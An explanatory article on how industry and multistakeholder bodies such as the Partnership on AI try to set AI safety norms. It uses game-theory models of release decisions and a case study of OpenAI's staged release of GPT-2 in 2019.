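# Industry and multistakeholder bodies as a way to set AI safety norms

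## What did AI safety strategists hope industry forums would do?

A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide how long to test each new system, how much of the research to publish and who may use the system. In the 2010s almost no law dealt with those choices. In 2016 companies began to join organisations that tried to work out common rules. Leading AI firms founded the Partnership on AI that year, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In late 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning another body, with the power to bind its members.

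Many people who worked on the risks of advanced AI placed hopes in such organisations because AI companies compete with each other. A company that spends three more months testing a model may lose customers, staff and investment to a rival that does not, so each company has a reason to test less than all of them would like. Strategists at universities and inside AI companies thought that rivals who met and talked might manage to be careful together. They made this argument in a handful of papers between 2018 and 2020, mostly with heavy hedging.

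### Kinds of body and kinds of release

The organisations differ in who sits on them, who pays for them and what they can enforce.

| Kind of body | Who sits on it | Who pays | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistakeholder body | Companies, civil society groups and academics, all as members | Usually the company members and charitable foundations | Little beyond its own conditions of membership; it produces shared guidance |
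| Industry body | Companies | The member companies, which also govern it | Only what the members agree to accept from one another |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Representatives of the industry, sometimes with outsiders on the board | The industry | Binding rules, with punishment for breaches, usually under a government regulator |

The Partnership on AI is a multistakeholder body, while the Frontier Model Forum is an industry body. Having civil society members lets a multistakeholder body claim to represent more than its funders, but it doesn't give the body power to make companies follow its advice.

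All these bodies try to create norms, which are shared expectations about how to behave, whether or not they are written down or enforced. The norms that matter most here concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time. A frontier decision is a leading developer's choice of whether, when and how to train, publish or release its most capable models.

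Developers can release a model in several ways. In a staged release, the developer releases the model in steps, by size or by audience, and looks for harm between steps, as OpenAI did in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2. With structured access, people use the model through a controlled interface, such as a website, without receiving the model itself, so the developer can restrict access if it discovers a problem after launch. With open weights, anyone can download the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer cannot in practice take these copies back, so a norm about open weights can only work if it is applied before release.

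### The hope in its own texts

Strategists' hopes for industry forums began with the view that institutions would matter as much as engineering. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2018) defined the governance problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions for the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. He treated the dangers as negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. He also thought that AI systems at odds with human values were much more dangerous if companies and countries were racing, because safety work takes time and money. He wrote that building the right institutions was "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks. He left the question of which institutions those were to future research, and warned that the agenda was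 neither comprehensive nor authoritative.

Six months earlier, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) had listed practices that companies might agree on. Its twenty-six contributors came from universities, think tanks, civil society groups and companies including OpenAI. They asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a result for security reasons, much as computer security researchers keep quiet about a flaw until the software's maker has had time to fix it. They pointed out that openness comes in degrees, from a vague description of an achievement, through an outline of the code, to the full code with a trained model and a tutorial. The less a lab shares, the more skill and computing power another group needs to reproduce the result, which slows both criminals and honest researchers.

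Brundage and colleagues suggested several mechanisms for study. A lab could assess the risks of a result before publishing it. A provider could keep a model on its own computers and let customers use it under set terms and limits on speed. They called this central access licensing, and it was a forerunner of structured access. Trusted organisations could share hazardous results only among themselves, and could accept random inspections by one another or by an agency they all accepted. They also imagined "coordinating institutions" that would hold back a paper until safeguards existed, while its authors kept the credit for being first.

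The inspection scheme is the closest that the report comes to a forum with real power over its members, but Brundage and colleagues posed it as a question. Their list of open problems included how a research community would adopt a system of risk assessment without regulation, and how to keep ethics standards from turning into "greenwash". They wrote that they wanted to start a discussion and had no specific solution to propose. In a footnote, they praised the Partnership on AI as one of several places where technical experts had made valuable contributions, but they gave it no particular task. They also left the "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups outside the report's scope, though they called such threats real and urgent. The report offers a good list of commitments that rivals might make to one another but does not explain why they would keep them.

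Other writers on publication norms saw that reaching agreement was itself a problem. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) calls for labs and publication venues to try different norms and share what they learn, with regular workshops at the major AI conferences. One challenge listed in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) is to build disclosure policies through a norm-setting process that is both legitimate and effective. A body that included companies, academics and civil society groups was an obvious candidate for that work.

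In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) distinguished two kinds of technical standards by what makes people follow them. A "network" standard becomes more beneficial as more people use it, just as a telephone is more useful the more telephones it can call. Once such a standard exists, self-interest keeps everyone to it. An "enforced" standard addresses problems like pollution, where each business gains by ignoring the rule while others bear the harm. It needs one institution to write it and another to check and reward compliance.

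In this scheme, safety rules for AI research fall in the same category as pollution rules. Cihon judged that a safety standard for basic research was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by the AI community, because research is too far removed from any sale for customers to demand certification. He looked to established standards bodies, chiefly the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), because governments, large purchasers and trade agreements already push firms to follow their standards. If competing labs publicly committed to such standards, he thought, they would trust one another more and learn something about each other's practices without having to publish dangerous research.

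Cihon had reservations about the Partnership on AI, a multistakeholder forum founded by leading AI firms, because its best practices did not benefit directly from the processes that spread formal standards and make them binding. They might still influence people who later wrote formal standards. He therefore suggested that the Partnership become a liaison to the ISO committee on AI, which would let it propose standards and comment on drafts but not vote on the final text. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft took part in the American committee that fed into the ISO committee's work. Progress was slow, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still describes AI standards work as concentrated on market efficiency and ethics. It also notes that it was often unclear what people meant by "standards" for frontier safety.

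The fullest account of why rivals might keep a bargain came from three researchers at OpenAI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competition could turn safety into a collective action problem, a situation in which all would gain if all cooperated but each believes that it does better by defecting. Cooperation in their sense is narrow. A company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and it remains free to compete on everything else. They named five conditions that make this easier:

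- High trust: each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- Shared upside: mutual cooperation is worth a lot.
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone does not lose much.
- Low advantage: a company that defects alone does not gain much.
- Shared downside: everyone does badly if everyone defects.

From these, Askell and colleagues derived four strategies: correct mistaken beliefs about how far interests conflict, do joint research, open AI development to more oversight, and reward or punish companies according to their conduct. They called these strategies "robustly desirable" but acknowledged limits to their analysis. They assumed that whoever came first would gain at least a moderate advantage, which they granted might not exist, and that companies were driven by profit alone, which they did not find plausible. They wrote that it was "far from a foregone conclusion"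 that such problems would arise or persist. They saw a place for industry self-regulation, but in a footnote they gave a condition, that a government regulator back it with meaningful sanctions. They suggested that such backing might explain why the American nuclear industry's scheme had a better reputation than the chemical industry's.

In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), also written for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe gave a different reason for doing such work early. He argued that a chief executive, a general or a head of state will eventually make an important decision, and that earlier research gives that person assets such as technical solutions, a shared sense of the risks, a more cooperative outlook and trustworthy advisers. He guessed that about 80 percent of the value of governance research lay in assets other than the answers it produced. He predicted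 that any plan written many years ahead was almost certain to fail, but that the people who had tried to write it would be better prepared. The essay does not discuss industry forums, but its reasoning suggests that they could be useful even without producing a successful rulebook, because years of meetings might leave rival companies with people who know one another and share a vocabulary.

The strategists were less confident about more specific proposals. Dafoe was sure that institutions mattered. Cihon and the OpenAI researchers thought cooperation was achievable with effort, but both recognized that voluntary agreements might need stronger backing.

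### From a meeting to a cost

None of these texts describes the whole path from an industry meeting to a delayed release, but together their claims describe one with four steps.

The first step is for companies to meet, because meeting builds trust. Askell and colleagues defined trust as confidence that the other side will cooperate, and noted that a company that shows more trust tends to receive more, while one that withdraws it sets off a decline. Public statements also help. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which some 1,300 AI and robotics researchers had signed by Cihon's count, call for teams to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Signing is easy, but from the signatures each company can learn that people at rival companies share its worry and know that their own rivals share it too.

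Discussion then has to produce a shared standard. It is almost impossible to prove that someone has broken a promise to "develop AI responsibly." Askell and colleagues list this problem among their own model's weaknesses, noting that there may be no clear line between keeping and breaking a vague agreement. A hypothetical rule that outside testers must have a model for four weeks before its launch would draw such a line.

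Once a standard exists, people can tell when a company deviates from it, but only if the company discloses what it did. The OpenAI researchers suggested that companies explain their release decisions, admit visitors to their labs and open individual systems to detailed scrutiny. As a warning, they pointed to arms control, where some parties had cited the difficulty of monitoring autonomous weapons as a reason not to accept strict rules at all. If companies cannot check on one another, the resulting doubt weakens the trust they started with.

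Last, companies seen breaking a norm have to end up worse off than those that follow it, and much of the theory depends on this step. Askell and colleagues listed as possible incentives public praise and criticism, economic rewards from governments, donors or customers, legal penalties, and benefits specific to the field, such as early access to the newest computing power. A voluntary forum directly controls little besides criticism. For the rest, it depends on customers, legislators and chip suppliers who may not be members and may not care.

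### Two labs and a release date

Suppose two labs have each finished a powerful model, and each can release it now or wait for more testing. The illustrative payoffs below cover everything a lab cares about, including money, reputation and the safety of the world. Each pair lists Lab A's payoff first and Lab B's second.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
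| **Lab A releases** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

Lab A does better by releasing whatever Lab B does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if Lab B waits, and 5 instead of 3 if Lab B releases. The same holds for Lab B, so both release and get 5 each, although each would get 8 if both waited, a situation game theorists call a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Trust does not help here. Askell and colleagues gave a general test for when a company should cooperate. Let *p* be the probability that Lab A gives to Lab B's waiting. Lab A should wait if

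*p* × 8 + (1 − *p*) × 3 > *p* × 10 + (1 − *p*) × 5.

The left side is 3 + 5*p* and the right side is 5 + 5*p*, so the right side is larger by 2 whatever the value of *p*. Even a lab that is certain of its rival's good faith does better by releasing, and it may benefit from that good faith.

If someone can impose a penalty of more than 2 on a lab for releasing early, waiting becomes the better choice whatever the other lab does. With a penalty of 3, a lab that releases while its rival waits gets 7 instead of the 8 it would get by waiting, and a lab that releases alongside its rival gets 2 instead of 3. Both labs therefore wait, and neither is penalised. This is the case for a self-regulatory organisation, or a law, that can impose such a penalty.

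Repeated releases can also give labs a reason to wait. If a lab jumps ahead on one model, its rival may never wait for it again. The lab then gains 2 once and loses 3, the difference between 8 and 5, in every later round. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile if the lab values each round at least 40 percent as much as the one before. Askell and colleagues argued that in general repeated games are easier to solve, but that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played only once.

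Suppose instead that there is no penalty, but the payoff for releasing alone falls from 10 to 7, perhaps because customers distrust a model that has had less testing than its rival. The other payoffs stay the same. Lab A now prefers to wait if Lab B waits, for 8 against 7, and still prefers to release if Lab B releases, for 5 against 3. Each lab wants to do what the other does. This is called a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but must settle for a hare if they hunt alone.

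In this game, Lab A's best choice depends on *p*, its confidence that Lab B will wait. Waiting is worth 3 + 5*p* and releasing 5 + 2*p*, so Lab A should wait if *p* is above two thirds. A forum that raises each lab's confidence from one half to three quarters therefore moves both from releasing to waiting, even if it has no power to punish anyone. Talk alone can be enough to do this, but it may not be, because a lab that intends to release still gains from persuading the other to wait (7 against 5), and a careful rival will discount its assurances.

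Much of the disagreement about industry forums is over whether the companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. Askell and colleagues noted that every adjustment that solves a Prisoner's Dilemma also solves a Stag Hunt, but only some adjustments that solve a Stag Hunt also solve a Prisoner's Dilemma. A forum that offers only conversation is a remedy for a Stag Hunt, the easier of the two. Cihon's comparison of safety rules with pollution implies that the companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

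Even in the easier game, the forum can fail if a third firm stays outside it. Suppose that this firm releases a comparable model while the two members are waiting, and that its release hurts them as much as a release by the other member would. Each member then gets 3 for waiting and 5 for releasing, so both release. Neither has deceived the other, and they may still trust each other, but that trust doesn't cover the third firm. The two-thirds threshold applies to the chance that every capable rival waits. If a lab thinks each rival is 85 percent likely to wait, independently of the others, the chance that two rivals both wait is 72 percent, which is high enough for the lab to wait too. With three rivals, the chance drops to 61 percent, and the lab should release.

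Penalties have the same problem if membership is voluntary. Once the outsider has released, a member facing a penalty of 3 gets 3 by waiting and 2 by releasing, so it does better to wait if it stays in the body. But it could resign and release without penalty, which would get it 5. A voluntary body therefore can't enforce a penalty larger than what membership is worth to a member, because the member would leave instead.

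The example leaves out that companies can vary how much they test, may misjudge the risks, and may not know what their rivals have built. It also assumes that both labs prefer that both wait. A company that thinks further testing is pointless has different payoffs, and a forum would first have to convince it that more testing is useful.

### Consulted, adopted, decisive

"Influence" is too broad a term for judging whether such a hope came true, so it helps to distinguish three degrees of influence.

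A company has consulted a body if it asked for the body's views. A dated meeting, an acknowledgement in a paper, or a statement from either side is enough to show this, and such evidence is fairly easy to find. But consultation is weak evidence of anything more, because asking takes a company almost no effort and it can ask after it has made up its mind. The timing of the conversation relative to the decision matters more than the fact that it took place.

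The body's advice counts as adopted if it became practice. The practice has to match the advice in detail, such as the same kind of test or the same document at the same stage of release, and it has to begin after the advice. Even then, the body may not have been the source. A body often writes down what some members already do, in which case the company influenced the body. The company and the body may also have drawn on the same people. Three people who worked at OpenAI wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation, and several contributors to the 2018 report on malicious use also worked there, so OpenAI could have taken up their ideas about careful release without a forum. The case for the body's influence is stronger if a company cites the guidance, or if members take up a practice that similar firms outside the body do not.

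An industry body was decisive if it changed a company's decision, and showing that requires knowing what the company would otherwise have done. A lab whose own incentives already favour waiting will wait with or without a forum, so its caution isn't evidence of the forum's power. Good evidence would show that the company had a plan, the body intervened and the company then did something different, with no regulator, security flaw or commercial setback that would explain the change equally well. This evidence is usually found in internal documents, testimony or the recollections of people on both sides, and companies seldom publish it. A company can also follow a body's advice on documentation for years without the body ever affecting whether or when it releases a model.

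Dafoe's argument about assets complicates the test. If most of the value lies in people and shared understanding, a forum might change a decision through someone who attended its meetings years earlier, without any document recording the connection. The lack of a written record therefore does not prove that a forum had no effect, but anyone who claims such an effect still has to name the person, the idea and the decision.

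## How was the Partnership on AI built, and what could it ask of its members?

On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind, a London AI lab that Google owned, announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. The Partnership on AI's tenth-anniversary timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*, lists five founding companies and leaves out DeepMind. Apple joined in January 2017, and Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) described it as another founding member.

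The two interim co-chairs came from competing companies. Eric Horvitz was a managing director at Microsoft Research, and Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind. According to a launch report, *Facebook Google Microsoft Partnership on AI artificial intelligence benefits*, they invited any technology company, research group or non-profit to join and promised to share leadership equally between companies and others. They were already talking to OpenAI, then a non-profit lab.

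The Partnership on AI's first goal, according to its *About Us* page, is to develop and share best practices for researching, developing, testing and fielding AI, or putting it into use. That remit included the decisions that worried AI safety strategists. Francesca Rossi, an AI ethics researcher at IBM, told Quartz that this work mattered more than the companies' rivalry (*Facebook, Google, Amazon, IBM, and Microsoft created a partnership*). Quartz also reported that the group wanted to calm public fears about AI, and that nobody could yet say what it would do if a member broke its ethical code.

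That code consists of eight tenets, which members "endeavor to uphold", in the words of the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*. Most describe attitudes, such as listening to the public and building trust among engineers. Members also promise to oppose AI that would violate human rights or international conventions, which is the closest the code comes to a prohibition. Its closest equivalent to a safety rule is a promise to work for AI that is robust and reliable and stays within secure limits.

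The tenets do not require members to test a model for a set time, delay a release, explain a decision or allow inspections. If one company tested a model for a week and another tested a similar one for six months, both could truthfully say they had tried to make it reliable. A news report, *Partnership on AI PAI welcomes first China Baidu member* (2018), noted that members made no legally binding promises.

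### Who governs, who writes and who pays

The Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of board directors from companies and non-profit organisations, according to its *Transparency and Governance* page. The first board had six directors with backgrounds in civil society, universities and philanthropy and six from companies, so neither group could outvote the other. Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft each had a seat, and Google and DeepMind took turns in the sixth.

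The board approves the overall research strategy, but its directors do not decide what individual projects conclude. The Partnership on AI says this is meant to stop directors from dictating recommendations, including those that could reduce the founding companies' profits. The drawback is that if Microsoft's director has no say over what a recommendation contains, publishing it does not commit Microsoft to anything.

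The detailed work began in 2018 with working groups on four subjects: fairness and accountability, AI and labour, the social effects of AI, and "safety-critical" AI, meaning systems whose failure could do serious harm. Steering committees of members and outside experts later did similar work, including on the Partnership's 2023 guidance for releasing large general-purpose models. The Partnership's own employees produced its policy papers. VentureBeat reported in *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a paper, and its governance page doesn't describe members voting on finished documents. An outsider therefore usually can't tell whether a company argued for a recommendation, argued against it or didn't take part.

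The Partnership asked somewhat more of the organisations that supported its Synthetic Media Framework, a set of practices from 2023 for creating and sharing AI-generated images, audio and video. Drafting took about a year and drew on input from start-ups, social media platforms, news organisations, advocacy groups and the public. Ten organisations supported the framework at its launch. According to the Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), each supporter had to write a case study of how it applied the practices. The Partnership published sixteen of these in 2024, including ones from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Eighteen supporters had submitted case studies by the time of its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

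This duty was useful because case studies let outsiders compare a company's practice with the text it had endorsed. However, it applied only to organisations that volunteered, and each company wrote its own case study.

According to the Partnership's governance page, an organisation applies to join, the board approves the application, and a company then makes a yearly contribution. The page sets out no procedure for investigating, punishing or expelling a member. The board may well be able to expel members, since it decides who joins, but expulsion would be a weak threat. An expelled company would lose its place in the discussions and some reputation, but it would keep its customers, computing power and models.

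The founding companies funded the Partnership's early years with multi-year grants. The Partnership treats its main corporate income as charitable gifts for general use, so that a company cannot pay for a particular project or conclusion. The table draws on two US tax filings, the Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023) for 2020 and its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) for 2024. Each also gives figures for the year before.

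| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $6.1 million | $7.2 million | $12.8 million |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | $8.5 million | $12.0 million |
| 2023 | $6.5 million | $8.0 million | $6.6 million |
| 2024 | $9.0 million | $8.4 million | $7.2 million |

The Partnership spent more than it took in during three of these four years, and its reserves fell by almost half between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023. It employed 38 people in 2020 and 28 in 2024, and its work ranged from warehouse jobs and deepfakes to frontier models.

 

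Companies supplied 80 percent of the Partnership's income in 2024 and foundations 14 percent. In 2025 companies supplied 53 percent and foundations 47 percent, which made the organisation less dependent on the firms it advises, although one large grant can shift these shares considerably in such a small budget. The Partnership also depended on a few large donors, some of which may be foundations. According to its 2024 filing, it received $33.3 million in gifts, grants and membership fees over five years, and at least $15 million of that came from donors who had each given more than about $700,000. A company that gives money for general use cannot buy a particular finding with it, but it can still stop giving.

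### Members come and go

Nearly two dozen organisations joined the Partnership on AI in May 2017. By October 2018 it had more than 70 members, according to TechNode's *Baidu becomes first Chinese firm to join US-based group* (2018), and by 2020 it had more than 100, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups by VentureBeat's count. It reported 128 members in 16 countries for 2024. *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026), the Partnership's account of its July 2026 forum in Geneva, gives the total as more than 150 members in more than 20 countries.

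Most of these members will never train a frontier model. The 2025 list includes the BBC, Mastercard, UNICEF and the American Psychological Association, which can bring knowledge of how AI affects people but have no frontier release to delay. A norm about such releases depends more on the consent of perhaps half a dozen companies than on the number of members. Companies also leave the partnership. Xconomy named Intel, eBay, Salesforce and SAP among those that joined in 2017, and only Intel is on the 2025 list.

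The departure of Baidu, the Chinese search company, had the clearest bearing on competition between AI developers. Baidu, then working on self-driving cars and voice assistants, joined in October 2018 as the first Chinese member and left in 2020. Will Knight reported in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* that the company was said to have cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressures. Baidu stated that it still shared the Partnership's vision. Knight also described how worsening relations between the United States and China made joint work on AI harder, but that is not evidence that these tensions led Baidu to leave.

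Whatever the reason, the Partnership lost its only Chinese developer. American companies that feared Chinese competition could no longer use the forum to learn whether a Chinese rival would show the same restraint. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety and governance organisation, joined in 2025, but it does not build frontier models.

### Access Now resigns

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership in 2019 with reservations. In its announcement, *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it called ethical principles only a first step and wanted governments to enforce existing safeguards and create new binding ones. It resigned about a year later, in October 2020.

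In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. It had hoped to affect corporate behaviour, but it saw no sign that the Partnership had changed how member companies thought or led them to consult civil society regularly. It also said that members disagreed so deeply that the resulting documents were of little use to it. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and firm prohibitions, including a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. It had concluded that the Partnership would never support such a ban.

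Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied through VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. She said corporate members had already made some incremental choices because of their involvement, and gave the example of Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a deepfake detection competition that the Partnership oversaw. She also mentioned work on fairness but declined to name the companies. She said the Partnership judged case by case where a public position would do most good, and that on facial recognition it had tried to inform the debate rather than take a position.

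The two accounts partly agree, since Lyons conceded that the Partnership had yet to "meaningfully move the needle" on industry practice. Access Now had lost an argument about facial recognition, which might have coloured its judgement, and a forum can influence companies without adopting one member's policy. But Access Now had observed the Partnership as a member, and it had seen no change in the companies' attitude. Lyons's best public example shows companies joining a technical contest, but not giving up anything they wanted to do.

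### The charge of ethics washing

Critics explained such results more harshly, as "ethics washing", the display of ethical principles to escape binding rules. Rodrigo Ochigame had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, itself a member of the Partnership. In a December 2019 essay for The Intercept, Ochigame argued that the technology industry had promoted talk of "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. On this account, companies would accept voluntary principles, or mild regulation that called for technical adjustments, but opposed laws that would curb or ban a profitable technology.

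Facial recognition fits that description fairly well. Amazon and Microsoft sold it and had seats on the Partnership's board, and the Partnership took no position on whether anyone should use it. It did oppose algorithms that help courts decide whom to hold before trial, and a similar tool that the US Bureau of Prisons used to choose prisoners for early release. So it could criticise a use of AI in plain terms, but those positions threatened its main funders' interests much less than a ban on facial recognition would have.

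It is harder to show that the Partnership held back regulation. VentureBeat reported that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members at the time, had led or supported bans on facial recognition in major cities, state legislatures and Congress, so membership had not silenced them. Amazon and Microsoft suspended facial recognition sales to police in June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, which are a more likely cause than anything the Partnership did. Membership more plausibly hurt civil society groups by taking up their time. Access Now wrote that it wanted to put its efforts where they would achieve most, as more governments became willing to impose bans.

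Lyons defended the Partnership in a prepared statement, warning that a gulf between the developers of AI and the people it affects would limit progress and cause harm. Defenders also argue that a voluntary forum can bring in companies that would refuse to attend one with powers to punish them, and that it gives critics a chance to question engineers and executives directly. The Partnership says conversations among its members in 2019 inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a technical standard for recording where media came from.

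If that credit is right, the forum produced something substantial through discussion alone. However, a provenance standard is a favourable case because it becomes more useful to each company as others adopt it, like the "network" standards that Cihon described. A company that delays a profitable model gets no such benefit. The defence also depends on critics remaining members. The ACLU is still a member and has had a director on the board, but Amnesty, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, all members in 2020, are missing from the 2024 and 2025 lists, which give no reason.

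### The Partnership at ten

In 2025 the Partnership published three reports on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, including one on detecting agents' failures as they happen. It started a programme on AI and human connection, a committee on the use of AI within businesses and its first regional committee, for Europe. It also contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. This contribution is some evidence against the claim that the Partnership exists to prevent all regulation, though Ochigame's argument allowed for companies accepting mild rules to avoid severe ones.

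At its Geneva forum in July 2026, the Partnership announced two projects to check whether promises lead to results. The Global AI Progress Hub will be a public website where organisations record their actions and the outcomes. A yearly report will assess whether those actions have had real effects, and a working group that includes non-members will guide its method. The Partnership expects to open the hub in spring 2027. Partners such as BBC StoryWorks and the think tank New America made early contributions.

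An independent assessment could fill some of the gaps in the tenets, because others can check what a company reports about its actions. How useful it is for decisions about frontier AI will depend on whether leading developers submit details of their testing and releases, and whether the assessors are willing to name a company that falls short. The Partnership's plan for 2027 to 2031 centres on trust, human connection, well-being and shared prosperity, so frontier releases are unlikely to be its main concern.

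Several of the companies that make those releases still belong to the Partnership. Its 2025 member list includes Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In December 2025, each of these except IBM had an employee who held or shared a board seat. The list does not include Anthropic, Elon Musk's company xAI or any Chinese developer. Anthropic instead belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

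## Did the Partnership on AI shape the staged release of GPT-2?

The release of GPT-2 in 2019 is a good early test of the Partnership on AI's influence, because OpenAI, the Partnership and outside researchers all left dated records of it. OpenAI announced in February that it would hold back the full model, and discussed that choice at a dinner with the Partnership a few weeks later.

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word in a text. Given a sentence or two, it can continue in the same style for several paragraphs. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages and built it in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters.

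| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI releases the 124-million-parameter model and withholds the three larger ones |
| Early March | The Partnership and OpenAI co-host a dinner on publishing risky research |
| May | OpenAI releases the 355-million model and offers the two larger ones to chosen researchers |
| Late May | The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI present Grover, a similar model |
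| June | Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, announces a copy of GPT-2, then decides not to release it |
| 20 August | OpenAI releases the 774-million model |
| 22 August | Two students at Brown University release a copy of the 1.5-billion model |
| September | Salesforce releases CTRL, a slightly larger model, after consulting the Partnership's staff |
| 5 November | OpenAI releases the 1.5-billion model |

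### What OpenAI feared and what it checked

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake content, and automate spam and phishing. In February it therefore released only the smallest model, along with a technical paper and some code for generating text. It first gave that model's size as 117 million parameters and later as 124 million. OpenAI withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code.

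OpenAI called its decision to hold back GPT-2 an experiment and admitted that the decision might be wrong. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but it hoped that holding it back would keep the number of such groups small at first and give researchers time to discuss what to do about stronger models.

The fullest account of how OpenAI reached this point is Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. A senior employee remembered people urging OpenAI not to release the model before the November 2018 US midterm elections. The model kept improving, and a month or two later the same employee alarmed colleagues by posting fake news about Brexit that he or she had generated with it on a laptop in an airport. The decision was also partly symbolic, because OpenAI's policy staff wanted to change publishing habits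 before models became truly dangerous. They also felt pressed for time. In January 2019 Google researchers had described a related design and listed writing long, realistic articles among its exciting uses, and OpenAI expected Google to release such a model in the usual way.

The thinking behind the decision came from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, had since moved to OpenAI and was heavily involved in the GPT-2 decision, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). OpenAI thanked eleven people, including Allan Dafoe, for comments on drafts of its announcement, but did not mention the Partnership.

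At this stage OpenAI had published no plan for the larger models beyond a promise to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a staged release by model size and said it would share the larger models with selected research institutions. It called the sharing arrangement "partnership-based sharing", but this was unrelated to the Partnership on AI.

Under the sharing scheme, partner institutions signed a non-commercial legal agreement. Researchers could use the model only for an agreed project and could not pass it on. Some partners received the model itself, while others could only send text to it through a secure interface. In August, OpenAI named four partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. They studied whether readers fall for machine-written disinformation, how extremists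 might use GPT-2, what biases it had and how to detect its output.

OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model before it could learn much from those studies. It weighed how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help the model needed, whether others would soon publish something similar, any signs of misuse, the demand for beneficial uses, and the views of outside experts. It judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the largest, and thought many groups could already build a comparable model. It had little evidence to go on. Shevlane was told that a month earlier, a member of OpenAI's policy team had warned a colleague that they did not have nearly enough research to make good decisions.

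By August, *Release strategies and the social impacts of language models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) had reported what OpenAI had learned so far. It explained that larger models tend to produce coherent text more reliably, so findings from a small model could guide what OpenAI did with a bigger one. OpenAI also published its legal agreement for other labs to copy. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* concluded that coordination was difficult but possible, since several groups had built systems able to train a full-sized model and none had publicly released one. Five organisations had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*.

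The Cornell researchers had shown people text from GPT-2 and asked whether it was credible as a *New York Times* article. More than 70 percent said yes. MIT Technology Review reported that readers believed real *New York Times* articles only slightly more often. This supported one of OpenAI's original fears, but OpenAI still released the 774-million-parameter model. It left the full model for later, and new findings or signs of misuse could still change that plan.

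They did not. In OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the lab gave the average credibility scores that people in a Cornell survey had assigned to text from three sizes of the model, on a scale of 10:

| Model | Credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI reasoned that releasing the full model was more acceptable because it was only slightly more convincing than the one already public. The announcement gave no sample sizes, so a reader cannot tell whether the 0.19 difference between the two was more than chance. The larger jump, of 0.65, came with the model that OpenAI had released in August. One weakness of staged release is that a lab that compares each model only with the previous release can take a series of small steps that add up to a large one.

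The Middlebury researchers tested a more specific danger by fine-tuning GPT-2 (training it further on chosen texts) to represent four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could generate propaganda for each. Automatic detectors were not very accurate on this text, but they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The study showed that an extremist group could misuse GPT-2 in this way, but not that any had done so. OpenAI had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no code, instructions or actual cases, and it acknowledged that it could not see every threat.

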